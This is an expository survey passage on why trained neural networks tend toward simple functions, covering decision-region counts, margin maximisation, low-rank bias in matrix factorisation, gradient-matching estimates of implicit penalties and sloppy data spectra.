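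The capacity bound rises about 85-fold from the smallest network to the largest. On the second dataset, the measure does not grow this way, and the largest network has the fewest boundary states. The total number of regions still increases with network size on every dataset, so the larger networks compute more complicated functions. Most of the extra on/off boundaries form nested shells roughly parallel to the decision boundary and do not cross it. Snyder and Vishwanath describe them as moving away from the decision boundary during training, as if repelled.

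The last value, 22,000 for the largest network on the third dataset, does not fit this pattern. It is about 27 times the middle network's score and 12 times the smallest network's. The largest network's decision boundary passed through 144 regions, although the three-layer network could fit the same data without error using 38. Solving the formula for $k$ gives between 500 and 600 parameters, compared with about 30 for the middle network. This difference should not exist if the data alone determined the complexity of the classifier.

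Snyder and Vishwanath nevertheless describe their bound as stable when networks become larger and deeper. In their defense, 22,000 is still about 32 times lower than the capacity bound, and the measure counts a tiny bend as much as a large one, so a boundary with 144 pieces could look much like one with 38. The middle network also scored lower than the smallest, so the three values show no steady trend. But Snyder and Vishwanath give only one value for each combination, with no spread over random starts, and the exception occurs with the largest network on the most complicated data, which is the hardest test of the hypothesis.

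### Limits of the experiment

The measure is also hard to compute for high-dimensional inputs. Snyder and Vishwanath found the boundary states by evaluating each network on a fine grid of points covering the plane, but no such grid can cover the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. For digits, they therefore put a linear layer of four to six units in front of the network and searched that layer's outputs. They report values of the measure only for the two-dimensional datasets.

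The digit experiments show that training on real images can still produce memorisation. One network, trained on 1,000 images to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, classified every training image correctly but reached only 78% accuracy on new images. A component of its circuit mainly identified fours. The full network misclassified none of the fours in the training set but 45% of those in the test set. Snyder and Vishwanath replaced that component with a network they had trained separately to tell fours from the digits 5–9. The error on new fours fell to 9%, and overall accuracy rose to 83%.

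The main text attributes the simple classifiers to gradient descent, but according to an appendix, every experiment used Adam because it made the hardest dataset much easier to fit. The text also overstates the size of the networks. In one place it gives the nine-layer network about 700,000 parameters, which is roughly its capacity bound, but the network has only 1,743.

Another problem is that the measure's values describe what a network learned but do not guarantee its accuracy on new data. A VC bound requires a class of functions chosen in advance, but here the shape of the formula comes from the trained network. Snyder and Vishwanath acknowledge this and use the measure only informally for a single classifier.

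They would like to design models that keep this measure low by construction and can still fit the patterns typical of the real world, though they doubt that anyone can define those patterns clearly. They end by conjecturing that little would be lost, because the structure of real data already keeps the measure low in ordinary networks. The measure stayed low at every size on two small datasets, which supports the conjecture, but it did not on a third dataset.

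### How many regions a network uses

The total number of regions is an older measure of complexity. With one hidden layer of $m$ units and $n$ inputs, the boundaries where units switch on or off are flat and divide the input space into about $m^n/n!$ regions when $m$ is much larger than $n$. In deeper networks, the boundaries of later units can bend, and for some weights the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

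Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that such settings are untypical. For random weights and biases, and a network with $N$ units in total, where $N$ is at least $n$, the average number of regions per unit volume of input space is at most

$$\frac{(TN)^n}{n!}$$

The constant $T$ depends on how steeply the units respond to the input and how tightly their biases cluster. Depth affects $T$ only through these two quantities. A network can have exponentially many regions only if a typical unit switches on and off many times as the input moves across the space. That requires either very steep responses or precise coordination between the units. Random weights are unlikely to provide either, and both seem hard for gradient descent to learn.

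They then trained networks on MNIST and counted the regions in planes passing through the origin and two training images. The count started near $N^2/2$, or 1,800 for a network with three layers of 20 units. Over 20 passes through the data, it dipped slightly and recovered, but never came close to the exponential maximum.

Hanin and Rolnick report much the same on corrupted and random data, where more regions should have helped the network memorise. By this measure, trained networks are simple relative to their capacity whatever the data, and about as simple as they were before training. This suggests that their simplicity comes from the architecture and the initialisation. Structured data play little part, and gradient descent contributes mainly by not adding many regions. Arpit and colleagues, by contrast, found that random labels brought decision boundaries closer to the data, so whether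 the data appear to matter depends partly on how simplicity is measured.

However, region counts do not always stay near their starting value. In Snyder and Vishwanath's largest network, the count after training was 167, 622 or 2,884, depending on the dataset. Their networks started with all biases at zero, whereas Hanin and Rolnick's main theorem assumes random biases. This difference may explain part of the discrepancy.

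### Margin maximisation

Region counts don't explain why training on separable data should end near a straight line. The best-known theory of gradient descent on such data concerns the margin, which for a linear classifier is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent on a linear model converges to the separating line with the largest margin, even though the loss has no explicit term for the margin.

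They studied the logistic loss and others like it, which shrink exponentially as a correct prediction becomes more confident. Once the model classifies every point correctly, it can always lower such a loss by making its weights larger, so the weights grow without limit. After $t$ steps they are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ points in the direction of the largest margin, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows so slowly that it ceases to affect the direction.

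This happens because an example with score $q$ on the correct side contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-q}$. A point with a score of 5 therefore contributes about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. As the scores grow, almost the whole gradient comes from the points nearest the boundary, and the weights turn to move the boundary away from them. The starting weights stop mattering, whereas with squared error they can permanently change the solution.

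Convergence is very slow. For almost every dataset, the distance from the best direction shrinks as $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between passes 200 and 4,000 through the data, training error fell from 0.6% to zero and validation error fell from 11.1% to 8.9%. Meanwhile, validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 because larger weights make the remaining mistakes more confident.

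Adam behaves differently. On a small two-dimensional dataset, it separated the classes perfectly but had not reached the largest margin after two million passes through the data. The theorem therefore does not apply to Snyder and Vishwanath's experiments, both because of the optimizer and because they used deep networks. A linear model can only learn a line, so the theorem can explain which line training finds but not why a deep network would find one at all.

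Poggio, Liao and Banburski (2020) extended the argument to deep ReLU networks in *Complexity control by gradient descent in deep networks*. Rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change any predicted label, so the labels depend only on the direction of those weights. They argue that gradient descent on an exponential-type loss moves these directions towards the same stationary points as training with the size of each layer's weights held fixed. As the weights grow, those solutions come to maximise the margin, measured relative to the size of the weights.

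Poggio and colleagues regard this as the hidden control of complexity in deep learning. But they note that a deep network has many such solutions, which differ in test performance, and that the path of training determines which one it reaches. They do not explain what makes one solution better than another. They found no comparable mechanism for squared error and conjecture that deep networks trained with that loss do not, in general, reach minimum-norm solutions.

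The argument also applies to any labels the network can fit, including random ones. A network that has memorised noise can still increase its margin while its function remains complex. A large margin may favour the simpler functions among those that fit a given dataset exactly, but it does not explain why a network that could learn a curved boundary keeps a straight one.

### A proof that training ends in a linear classifier

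*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in one setting, a nonlinear network converges to a linear classifier. The network has a single hidden layer of $m$ leaky ReLU units, which output $z$ for positive input $z$ and $\alpha z$ for negative input, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. It is trained on the logistic loss by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The data must be linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that whenever $x$ is in the training set, so is $-x$, with the opposite label. If the starting weights are small enough and some technical conditions hold, then with probability at least $1 - 2^{-(m-1)}$ the network converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin.

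At the start of training, the outputs are close to zero, so every example contributes equally to the gradient. With symmetric data, these contributions add up to a single direction, the average of $y_i x_i$ over the training set, where $y_i$ is the label (+1 or −1). Each unit's weights grow exponentially along this direction or its opposite, and the random differences between the starting weights become negligible in comparison. By the time the outputs are large enough to make the examples' contributions unequal, the hidden layer has in effect only two distinct units, however wide it is.

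These two units point in opposite directions and have output weights of opposite sign. Writing $\phi$ for the leaky ReLU, they combine as

$$\phi(z) - \phi(-z) = (1 + \alpha)z$$

so their bends cancel and leave a linear function. From then on, the network behaves much like a linear model, and its boundary turns towards the largest margin. The proof fails only if all $m$ units happen to start on the same side, which gives the probability in the theorem. At a width of 10, the chance of this is 1 in 512.

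The proof shows what each possible cause contributes. The data provide a single direction for all units to follow, and gradient flow amplifies that direction. Small starting weights give the units time to line up before their outputs matter. The architecture then turns opposite units into a linear function. Margin maximisation alone would not guarantee a linear boundary. Lyu and colleagues give a symmetric dataset on which a nonlinear boundary is also a stationary point of the margin problem, so a network could in principle stop there. They had to follow training from the beginning to show that it does not.

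When the data are not symmetric, gradient flow can converge to a linear classifier that does not maximise the margin. Lyu and colleagues take any linearly separable dataset and add three positive points, one far from the boundary and two very close to it but far apart along it. With small starting weights, gradient flow again converges, with high probability, to a classifier with a straight boundary, even though a nonlinear classifier has a larger margin relative to the size of its weights. Margin maximisation therefore cannot explain the simplicity in this case.

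This result is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than margin theory is, but its scope is narrow. It covers networks with one hidden layer trained with infinitely small steps, not networks with nine hidden layers trained with Adam. The theorem for symmetric data also needs a strong assumption. One can make a dataset symmetric by adding a mirrored copy of every point, but the new labels are correct only if the true rule is linear. Earlier proofs show that networks whose weights start large and barely move can generalise well on separable data, but not that the classifier is linear. Lyu and colleagues left linearly non-separable data to future work.

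### Linear functions first on real images

Real image classes are rarely linearly separable, but a network trained on them may still learn a nearly linear classifier first. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues tested this in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), using two-class tasks such as digits 0–4 against 5–9 and CIFAR-10 animals against objects. They trained with ordinary SGD, small steps and no explicit regularisation.

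They needed to know how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for. Let $Y$ be the true label, $F$ the network's prediction and $L$ the linear classifier's. The mutual information $I(F;Y)$ is the amount that $F$ reveals about $Y$, and $I(F;Y|L)$ is the amount that it still reveals to someone who already knows $L$. The difference,

$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y|L)$$

is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains. If $\mu$ equals $I(F;Y)$, the network adds nothing to what the linear classifier already provides.

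Until the network matched the accuracy of the best linear classifier, $\mu$ stayed close to $I(F;Y)$, so nearly all of the network's progress was linear. After that, the network improved by learning nonlinear patterns, while $\mu$ levelled off and did not fall even when training continued to zero training error. The network therefore retained what it had learned first.

Two networks of similar accuracy will agree to some extent by chance. To allow for this, Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the calculation with a random classifier that was as informative about the labels as the linear one. In a task that separated the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance at the end of the linear phase, and the random classifier explained 31%. The comparison somewhat favours the linear classifier, because several linear classifiers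 did about equally well on this task and the researchers searched for the one that best matched the network.

They also caution that the network's decision boundary may be nonlinear and very complex in this early phase. Their measure records only how far the two classifiers agree on data like the training set, and two classifiers can agree on nearly all real images while differing greatly on other inputs. The result is therefore weaker than that of Snyder and Vishwanath, who could inspect the boundary across the whole plane, but it applies to photographs.

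In both settings, the structure of the task could determine when the classifier stops becoming more complicated. A linear classifier already fits every example in separable data, so there are no errors left for a curved boundary to correct. It misclassifies many photographs, however, and gradient descent goes on to learn more complicated functions that correct those errors.

*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proposes a theory of this progression for targets that depend on only a few of $d$ inputs. It defines the "leap" of a target as, roughly, the largest number of new inputs that the network has to discover at once. With inputs of +1 or −1, the target $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one input to those before it. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ alone has a leap of 3, because there is no simpler term from which the network could discover some of the inputs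 first. The conjecture is that training time grows as a power of $d$ determined by the leap. The network learns the target in stages, with the loss nearly flat between them.

The proof covers a special case with Gaussian inputs, two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD. The inputs have no preferred direction, so all the structure that guides training comes from the rule that produces the labels.

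## Matrix completion by gradient descent

Matrix completion is the task of filling in a table of numbers from some of its entries, such as predicting how viewers would rate films they have not seen. The observed entries are the training examples, and the average error on the hidden entries is the test error. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, chose this task because implicit regularisation seems to depend on the type of data, and nobody can describe real data mathematically. The structure of the data in matrix completion can be defined exactly, as low rank.

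A matrix has rank 1 if every row is a multiple of the same row. Film ratings would have rank 1 if all viewers had the same taste and differed only in generosity. In a matrix of rank $r$, every row is a weighted sum of the same $r$ rows. A $d \times d$ matrix of rank $r$ has $r(2d-r)$ degrees of freedom. For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5, that is 975 instead of 10,000, so a small share of the entries can determine the rest.

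Rank is a coarse measure, because a tiny change to one entry can raise it. Singular values give a finer one. Every matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces,

$$W = \sum_r \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top$$

where $u_r$ and $v_r$ are vectors of length 1 and the singular value $\sigma_r \ge 0$ gives the size of the piece. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, so a matrix with a few large singular values and many tiny ones is close to low rank. The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm. A standard method for matrix completion picks the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. It recovers a low-rank matrix exactly if enough entries are known and some technical conditions hold.

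### Full-size factors

Gradient descent on the entries of the matrix leaves the hidden entries at their starting values, because they do not appear in the loss and so have zero gradient. Suppose instead that the matrix is written as a product, $W = W_2W_1$, and gradient descent adjusts the two factors. Each entry of a factor affects a whole row or column of the product, so fitting an observed entry also changes hidden ones.

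Narrow factors would limit the rank of the product. For example, a 100 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 100 matrix has rank at most 5. Full-size square factors impose no limit, because setting $W_2 = W$ and $W_1$ to the identity matrix produces any $W$. The model therefore has the same capacity with or without the factorisation, and any tendency towards low rank has to come from training. The product is also a linear neural network with one hidden layer.

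Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tried to recover a symmetric 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 independent entries, so many matrices match the measurements. Gradient descent on full-size factors came close to the true matrix with small steps and starting weights near zero. Gradient descent on the matrix itself matched the measurements equally well but reconstructed the matrix poorly. With only 25 measurements, too few for any method to recover the matrix, gradient descent on the factors still reached a solution with a low nuclear norm.

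From these results they conjectured that training minimises the nuclear norm. The conjecture applies to training with infinitely small steps, starting from any full-rank matrix multiplied by a number $\alpha$. If the result approaches a limit as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, and that limit fits the data exactly, then they conjectured that no other exact fit has a smaller nuclear norm. They proved this only for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter, and the measurement matrices in matrix completion usually do not commute. The proof does cover the earlier example with squared weights, where training ended close to (0, 2.5), the exact fit with the smallest sum of weights.

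A search through small problems supported the conjecture. Gunasekar and colleagues took symmetric 3 × 3 matrices with four observed entries, tried ten values for each entry, and discarded the problems that had no valid solution. When the starting weights had a norm of 0.001 or less, most runs ended close to the minimum nuclear norm. The pattern weakened when the starting norm was 1.

They also used MovieLens, a collection of about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users.

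| Solution | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.2880 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.2631 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Gradient descent on the factors found a solution that predicted hidden ratings better than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, even though its nuclear norm was higher. The conjecture assumes infinitely small steps, which the experiment approximated coarsely, so this was weak evidence against it. Some of the simulated problems showed a similar gap, and Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledged that the conjecture might need to be weakened.

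### Why large singular values grow faster

Arora and colleagues examined this gap on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. With many observed entries, the minimum-nuclear-norm solution and the factorised models all converged to the true matrix, so the results did not distinguish one kind of bias from another. With few entries, the factorised models had a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution but were closer to low rank and more accurate. Products of three or four matrices did better than products of two. The proof for commuting measurements applies equally to any number of factors, so it cannot explain why depth mattered.

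They therefore derived an equation for how each singular value changes during training. For a product of $N$ factors,

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = -N\left(\sigma_r^2\right)^{1-1/N}\left\langle \nabla \ell(W),\, u_r v_r^\top \right\rangle$$

The term in angle brackets is the rate at which the loss would rise if piece $r$ of the matrix grew. The data affect the piece through this term, and the minus sign makes the piece grow when that would lower the loss. The factor in front comes from the factorisation and depends on the current size of the singular value.

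A single number shows where this factor comes from. Write $w$ as a product of $N$ equal factors, $w = a^N$. The gradient for one factor is $\ell'(w)$ multiplied by all the other factors, or $\ell'(w)a^{N-1}$. A change in one factor then affects $w$ only after another multiplication by $a^{N-1}$. Adding up the $N$ factors gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -N a^{2N-2}\,\ell'(w) = -N w^{2-2/N}\,\ell'(w)$$

If $w$ is small, so are its factors, and they slow its growth twice.

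With $N = 1$, there is no factorisation, and the speed at which a singular value moves does not depend on its size. With $N = 2$, a singular value of 1 moves 100 times as fast as one of 0.01 under the same pull, and with $N = 3$ it moves about 460 times as fast.

Small differences in pull therefore become large differences in size. For example, two singular values might start at 0.001, with the data pulling twice as hard on one as on the other. By the time the faster one reaches 1, the slower one has reached 0.50 without a factorisation, 0.032 with two factors and 0.006 with three. With three factors, the slower one would stay below 0.008 under these pulls, however large the faster one became.

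Once a few large pieces account for the observed entries, the gradient vanishes and the remaining pieces stop growing while they are still tiny. Otherwise, the gradient keeps acting on the remaining pieces until another one starts to grow quickly. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes singular values rising one after another. Arora and colleagues observed these late, sudden rises on both a random rank-5 matrix and 10,000 MovieLens ratings. The rises were sharper with three factors than with two.

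The size of the starting weights matters as much as the depth. In the example with two factors, starting at 0.1 instead of 0.001 would let the slower singular value reach 0.32 instead of 0.032. In the experiments by Arora and colleagues, smaller starting weights also brought two-factor models closer to low rank. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) points out that large enough starting weights can put training in the "lazy" regime, in which the weights hardly move.

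The equation assumes infinitely small steps and factors that start balanced, meaning roughly that neighbouring factors have matching sizes and directions. Factors whose weights start near zero are approximately balanced. The equation describes how fast singular values grow but not where training ends, so it does not prove that the final matrix has the lowest possible rank.

### A matrix for which every norm grows

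The nuclear norm and the rank often fall together, which makes it hard to tell which of them training reduces. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a problem that sets them against each other. Three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known, and the top-left entry $x$ is free:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every value of $x$ fits the data exactly. The determinant is always −1, so the rank is always 2 and the two singular values multiply to 1, which means that one shrinks as the other grows.

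| $x$ | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.1 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Effective rank is a continuous version of rank. Dividing the singular values by their sum gives a probability distribution, and the effective rank is the exponential of its entropy. It is 2 when there are two equal singular values and approaches 1 as one of them dominates. A preference for a small nuclear norm would lead to $x = 0$, whereas a preference for low rank would make $x$ as large as possible.

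Training drives $x$ towards infinity, in absolute value, if the determinant of the product is positive at the start. By the growth equation, when there are two or more factors, a singular value slows down as it approaches zero and never reaches it, so the determinant cannot change sign. Once the two entries of 1 are nearly fitted, a positive determinant requires $xz$ to exceed about 1, where $z$ is the bottom-right entry. Training also pushes $z$ towards its target of 0, so $x$ must grow in absolute value. When $z$ has fallen to 0.01, for example, $x$ must be above about 100.

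Half of random starting points meet this condition if their entries are independent and distributed symmetrically around zero. Flipping the signs of one row reverses the sign of the determinant, so positive and negative determinants are equally likely, and shrinking the starting weights does not change this. Training that starts with a negative determinant can reach an exact fit at a finite $x$.

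The theorem also requires infinitely small steps and balanced factors, and the divergence occurs only if the loss converges to zero. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss converges to zero for two factors whose product starts as a positive multiple of the identity matrix. For other cases they relied on experiments, in which the free entry grew as the loss fell. The growth followed the predicted curve for a while and then weakened. It followed the curve for longer with smaller steps, smaller starting weights or a third factor.

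This example rules out every norm, including the nuclear norm, as the quantity that training minimises. Any norm of a matrix must grow without limit when one entry does and the others stay bounded, so training here drives every norm towards infinity. Meanwhile, the effective rank falls towards 1, its lowest possible value.

The formal conjecture by Gunasekar and colleagues covers only cases in which training has a finite limit, so an entry that grows to infinity does not strictly contradict it. Changing the observed 0 to 0.1 avoids this complication. The exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm now has $x = 0.1$ and a norm of 2. If the determinant starts positive, training cannot end at an exact fit with $x$ below 10. At $x = 10$ the second row is a tenth of the first, so the matrix has rank 1, and its nuclear norm is 10.1.

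Razin and Cohen conclude that minimising rank describes the bias better than minimising a norm. They found the same tendency in experiments on factorised tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions and correspond to a type of nonlinear network. *Bilinear Sequence Regression* (2024), which studies a model of learning from long sequences, gives further evidence against the nuclear norm. In that model, gradient descent from small weights recovered the target from fewer examples than the minimum-nuclear-norm method needed, and the minimum-nuclear-norm solution was not a stable stopping point for training.

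### What the low-rank preference depends on

Gradient descent is biased towards low-rank solutions only if the matrix is factorised and the starting weights are small. Without the factorisation, gradient descent leaves the hidden entries at their starting values. With large starting weights, the singular values do not separate as strongly. The factorisation alone does not exclude bad solutions, since full-size factors can represent every matrix that fits the observed entries exactly.

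All of these experiments trained the factors with some version of gradient descent, so they do not show whether gradient descent is necessary. Factors drawn at random until they fit the data might also tend to have low rank. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) addresses this question. The loss function also matters. Soudry and colleagues note that for an exponential loss, where training maximises a margin, the corresponding result for factorised matrices does not depend on the starting weights.

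The data affect the growth equation only through the pull on each singular value. The bias is therefore present whether or not the true matrix has low rank, but it cannot keep the learned matrix simple if the observed entries are noise. Suppose we observe 2,000 entries of a 100 × 100 matrix, all of them random numbers. Matrices of rank 10 have only 1,900 degrees of freedom, so an exact fit almost always needs a rank of at least 11. If we observe all 10,000 entries and they are random, an exact fit almost always needs the full rank of 100. If the observed entries come from a rank-5 matrix, an exact fit of rank 5 always exists. As with random labels, this difference between structured data and noise would appear with any method that fits the data exactly.

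A low-rank bias improves predictions only when the true matrix is close to low rank. If the hidden entry in the 2 × 2 example is actually 0, training from a positive determinant makes the prediction error grow without limit as the fit to the three known entries improves. A preference for small norms would have given the right answer.

Matrix completion supports part of the hypothesis. On low-rank data, gradient descent can find a simple solution in a model that could represent any matrix, and the growth equation explains how. But the model is linear, and researchers chose its structure to make the analysis possible. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, still treat the extension to realistic nonlinear networks as a conjecture.

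### Estimating a regulariser from gradients

For most networks, nobody can derive an equation like the one for singular values. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the bias instead. Its method, gradient matching, searches for a penalty that would have the same effect as the training procedure if added to the loss.

Suppose training ends at weights $\hat\theta$ where the gradient of the loss $L$ is not zero, for instance because someone stopped it early. If $\hat\theta$ were the minimum of the loss plus a penalty $R$, the two gradients would cancel there:

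$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) = -\nabla L(\hat\theta)$$

The researcher chooses a family of penalties with adjustable coefficients and finds the coefficients for which the penalty's gradient comes closest to cancelling the loss's gradient at the point where training stopped. For example, suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 3)^2$ and training stops at $\theta = 2$, where the loss's gradient is −1. The penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ has a gradient of $2\lambda$ there, so the two gradients cancel when $\lambda = 0.5$. Minimising the loss with this penalty does give $\theta = 2$. A second version compares each update during training with the update an unregularised reference procedure would have made.

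Rudoler and colleagues first tested the method on ReLU networks trained with known penalties on the absolute and squared sizes of the weights. They recovered the penalties' strengths accurately in the middle of the range. Weak penalties left too little signal, and strong ones pushed many weights close to zero, where the smoothed penalty on absolute size behaves like the penalty on squares.

They then studied implicit effects that theory had already described. In linear regression, stopping gradient descent early is equivalent to adding a particular quadratic penalty. With ten weights, this penalty has 55 unknown coefficients, but one trained model gives only ten equations. They recovered the whole penalty by combining models trained on ten different datasets. The method also recovered the strength of a penalty on large gradients that arises because training steps have a finite size.

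A simplified penalty with ten coefficients, fitted to a single model, differed from the penalty that theory predicts, but retraining with it reproduced the early-stopped weights exactly. Reproducing a solution is therefore not enough to identify the penalty. The same is true in the one-weight example, where the penalty $|\theta|$ also has a gradient of 1 at $\theta = 2$ and leads to the same answer.

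The method did worse on dropout, whose effect in deep networks has no simple formula. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 MNIST classifiers and fitted a penalty on the sum of squared weights. The penalty explained only a small part of the loss gradient. For one configuration, they retrained ten networks with the fitted penalty in place of dropout. Median test accuracy was 98.345% with dropout, 97.85% with the penalty and 97.86% with neither. This is evidence against the penalty they tried, but it doesn't rule out others. The method can only test penalties that someone has proposed.

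Estimates also become unstable when two candidate penalties have similar gradients, and the score for how well a penalty fits becomes unreliable when the loss gradient is close to zero. The second limit is serious for matrix completion because the loss gradient is zero at every exact fit, whatever its rank. Comparing updates with the loss gradient would not help either, because gradient descent on the factors follows that gradient exactly, leaving no deviation for a penalty to explain. A comparison with gradient descent on the whole matrix would reveal a difference, but Arora and colleagues note that with three or more factors, no added penalty can reproduce the training path exactly.

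## Datasets whose variation lies in few directions

Low rank gave matrix completion an exact definition of structure. Photographs have a looser version of this property: they vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. For example, take four pictures of two pixels each, with brightness measured relative to the average: (5, 3), (3, 5), (−5, −3) and (−3, −5). The input correlation matrix averages the product of each picture with its own transpose:

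$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 17 & 15 \\ 15 & 17 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the average squared brightness of each pixel. The 15s are positive because the two pixels tend to be bright or dark together. An eigenvector of this matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the average squared extent of the data along that direction. Here the eigenvalue is 32 for overall brightness, where both pixels change together, and 2 for contrast, where one brightens as the other darkens. Overall brightness therefore accounts for 32/34, or about 94%, of the variation.

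A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so the dataset's correlation matrix has 3,072 eigenvalues. Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, report that the eigenvalues of typical classification datasets drop sharply at first, and that each of the many small ones that remain is a roughly constant fraction of the one before. They call such a spectrum "sloppy", a term from systems biology, where researchers fitting models with many unknown rate constants found that some combinations of those constants could change by orders of magnitude with hardly any effect on the predictions.

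*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) shows the same decay in CIFAR-10 pixels, text passages and bird recordings. For text, the paper uses the internal features of BERT, a trained language model, so some of that decay may come from BERT rather than the text.

### The same decay inside the network

Yang and colleagues asked whether a network inherits the spectrum of its training data. They examined two matrices that have a row and a column for every weight. The Hessian contains the second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum, moving the weights a distance $t$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\lambda t^2/2$, so the weights can move far along a direction with a small eigenvalue at little cost. The Fisher information matrix measures how much the predicted probabilities change:

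$$F = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p_w(y|x)\, \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)\, \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)^\top$$

Here $p_w(y|x)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to label $y$ for input $x$. The true labels affect $F$ only through the trained weights.

In a ten-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the eigenvalues of both matrices decayed much like those of the photographs. Mao's doctoral thesis, *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (2025), which includes this work, reports that the spectra looked similar before training and halfway through it. The decay therefore does not depend on gradient descent having fitted the labels.

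The architecture also contributes small eigenvalues. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) found that the few largest eigenvalues of the Hessian depend on the data, while the bulk near zero depends on the architecture. Enlarging the network left the large eigenvalues in place, and the rest clustered more tightly around zero. Replacing MNIST images with random inputs in the same network changed the spectrum before and after training.

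Yang and colleagues proved that the sum of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues is at most the corresponding sum for the inputs, multiplied by a factor that depends on the sizes of the weights. This bound does not determine how the eigenvalues are spread. A second result bounds the individual eigenvalues for each layer, using the spectrum of that layer's activations (the outputs of its units). But it repeats each activation eigenvalue once for every unit in the next layer, so with 600 units the guaranteed decay is 600 times slower. Yang and colleagues could prove that sloppy inputs produce sloppy activations only in special cases, such as infinitely wide layers with bounded weights.

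They also trained networks on synthetic data that were not sloppy. The inputs were random vectors of 200 numbers, and the $i$-th eigenvalue of their covariance matrix was proportional to $e^{-ci}$. A randomly initialised teacher network assigned each input to one of ten classes. Student networks then trained with Adam on 50,000 examples until they fitted every label. The first 20 directions hold 86% of the variance at $c = 0.1$ but only 11% at $c = 0.001$.

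After their initial drop, the eigenvalues of the Hessian and Fisher matrix fell by about three orders of magnitude with $c = 0.1$ but levelled off with $c = 0.001$. When the inputs were not sloppy, the students fitted the training data perfectly but generalised poorly. On sloppy inputs, a perfect fit did not hurt generalisation, and larger students did better than smaller ones with the same teacher and inputs.

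The architecture and optimiser stayed the same, so the data caused the difference, but changing the inputs also changed the difficulty of the task. A random teacher responds mostly to the directions in which its inputs vary most, so on sloppy inputs the labels depend on few directions, and 50,000 examples cover those directions much more densely. A nearest-neighbour classifier would probably benefit too. The total variance also changed with $c$. The eigenvalue formula gives about 48 at $c = 0.1$ and 9 at $c = 0.001$.

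### PAC-Bayes bounds and effective dimension

A PAC-Bayes bound extends the description-length guarantee from a single function to a distribution over networks. Before seeing the data, choose a prior distribution $P$ over the weights. After training, choose another distribution $Q$, usually centred on the trained weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average error on new data of networks drawn from $Q$ is at most

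$$\text{training error of } Q + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(Q, P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

The KL divergence measures how far $Q$ is from the prior $P$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one function $h$ with prior probability $2^{-K(h)}$, the divergence is $K(h)\ln 2$, the same complexity term as in the description-length bound. Spreading $Q$ more widely can lower the divergence, but it raises the training error if the network is sensitive to its exact weights.

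A sloppy Hessian makes the trade-off easier. Yang and colleagues took $P$ to be a Gaussian centred on the initial weights, with variance $1/\epsilon$ in every direction. They chose $Q$ by minimising a simplified version of the bound, approximating the loss by a quadratic around the trained weights. The best $Q$ then has variance

$$\frac{1}{2(n-1)\lambda_i + \epsilon}$$

along the Hessian's $i$-th eigenvector. Where $\lambda_i$ is much smaller than $\epsilon/2(n-1)$, $Q$ is almost as wide as the prior, and its shape in that direction adds almost nothing to the divergence. They define the effective dimension as the number of eigenvalues above this threshold.

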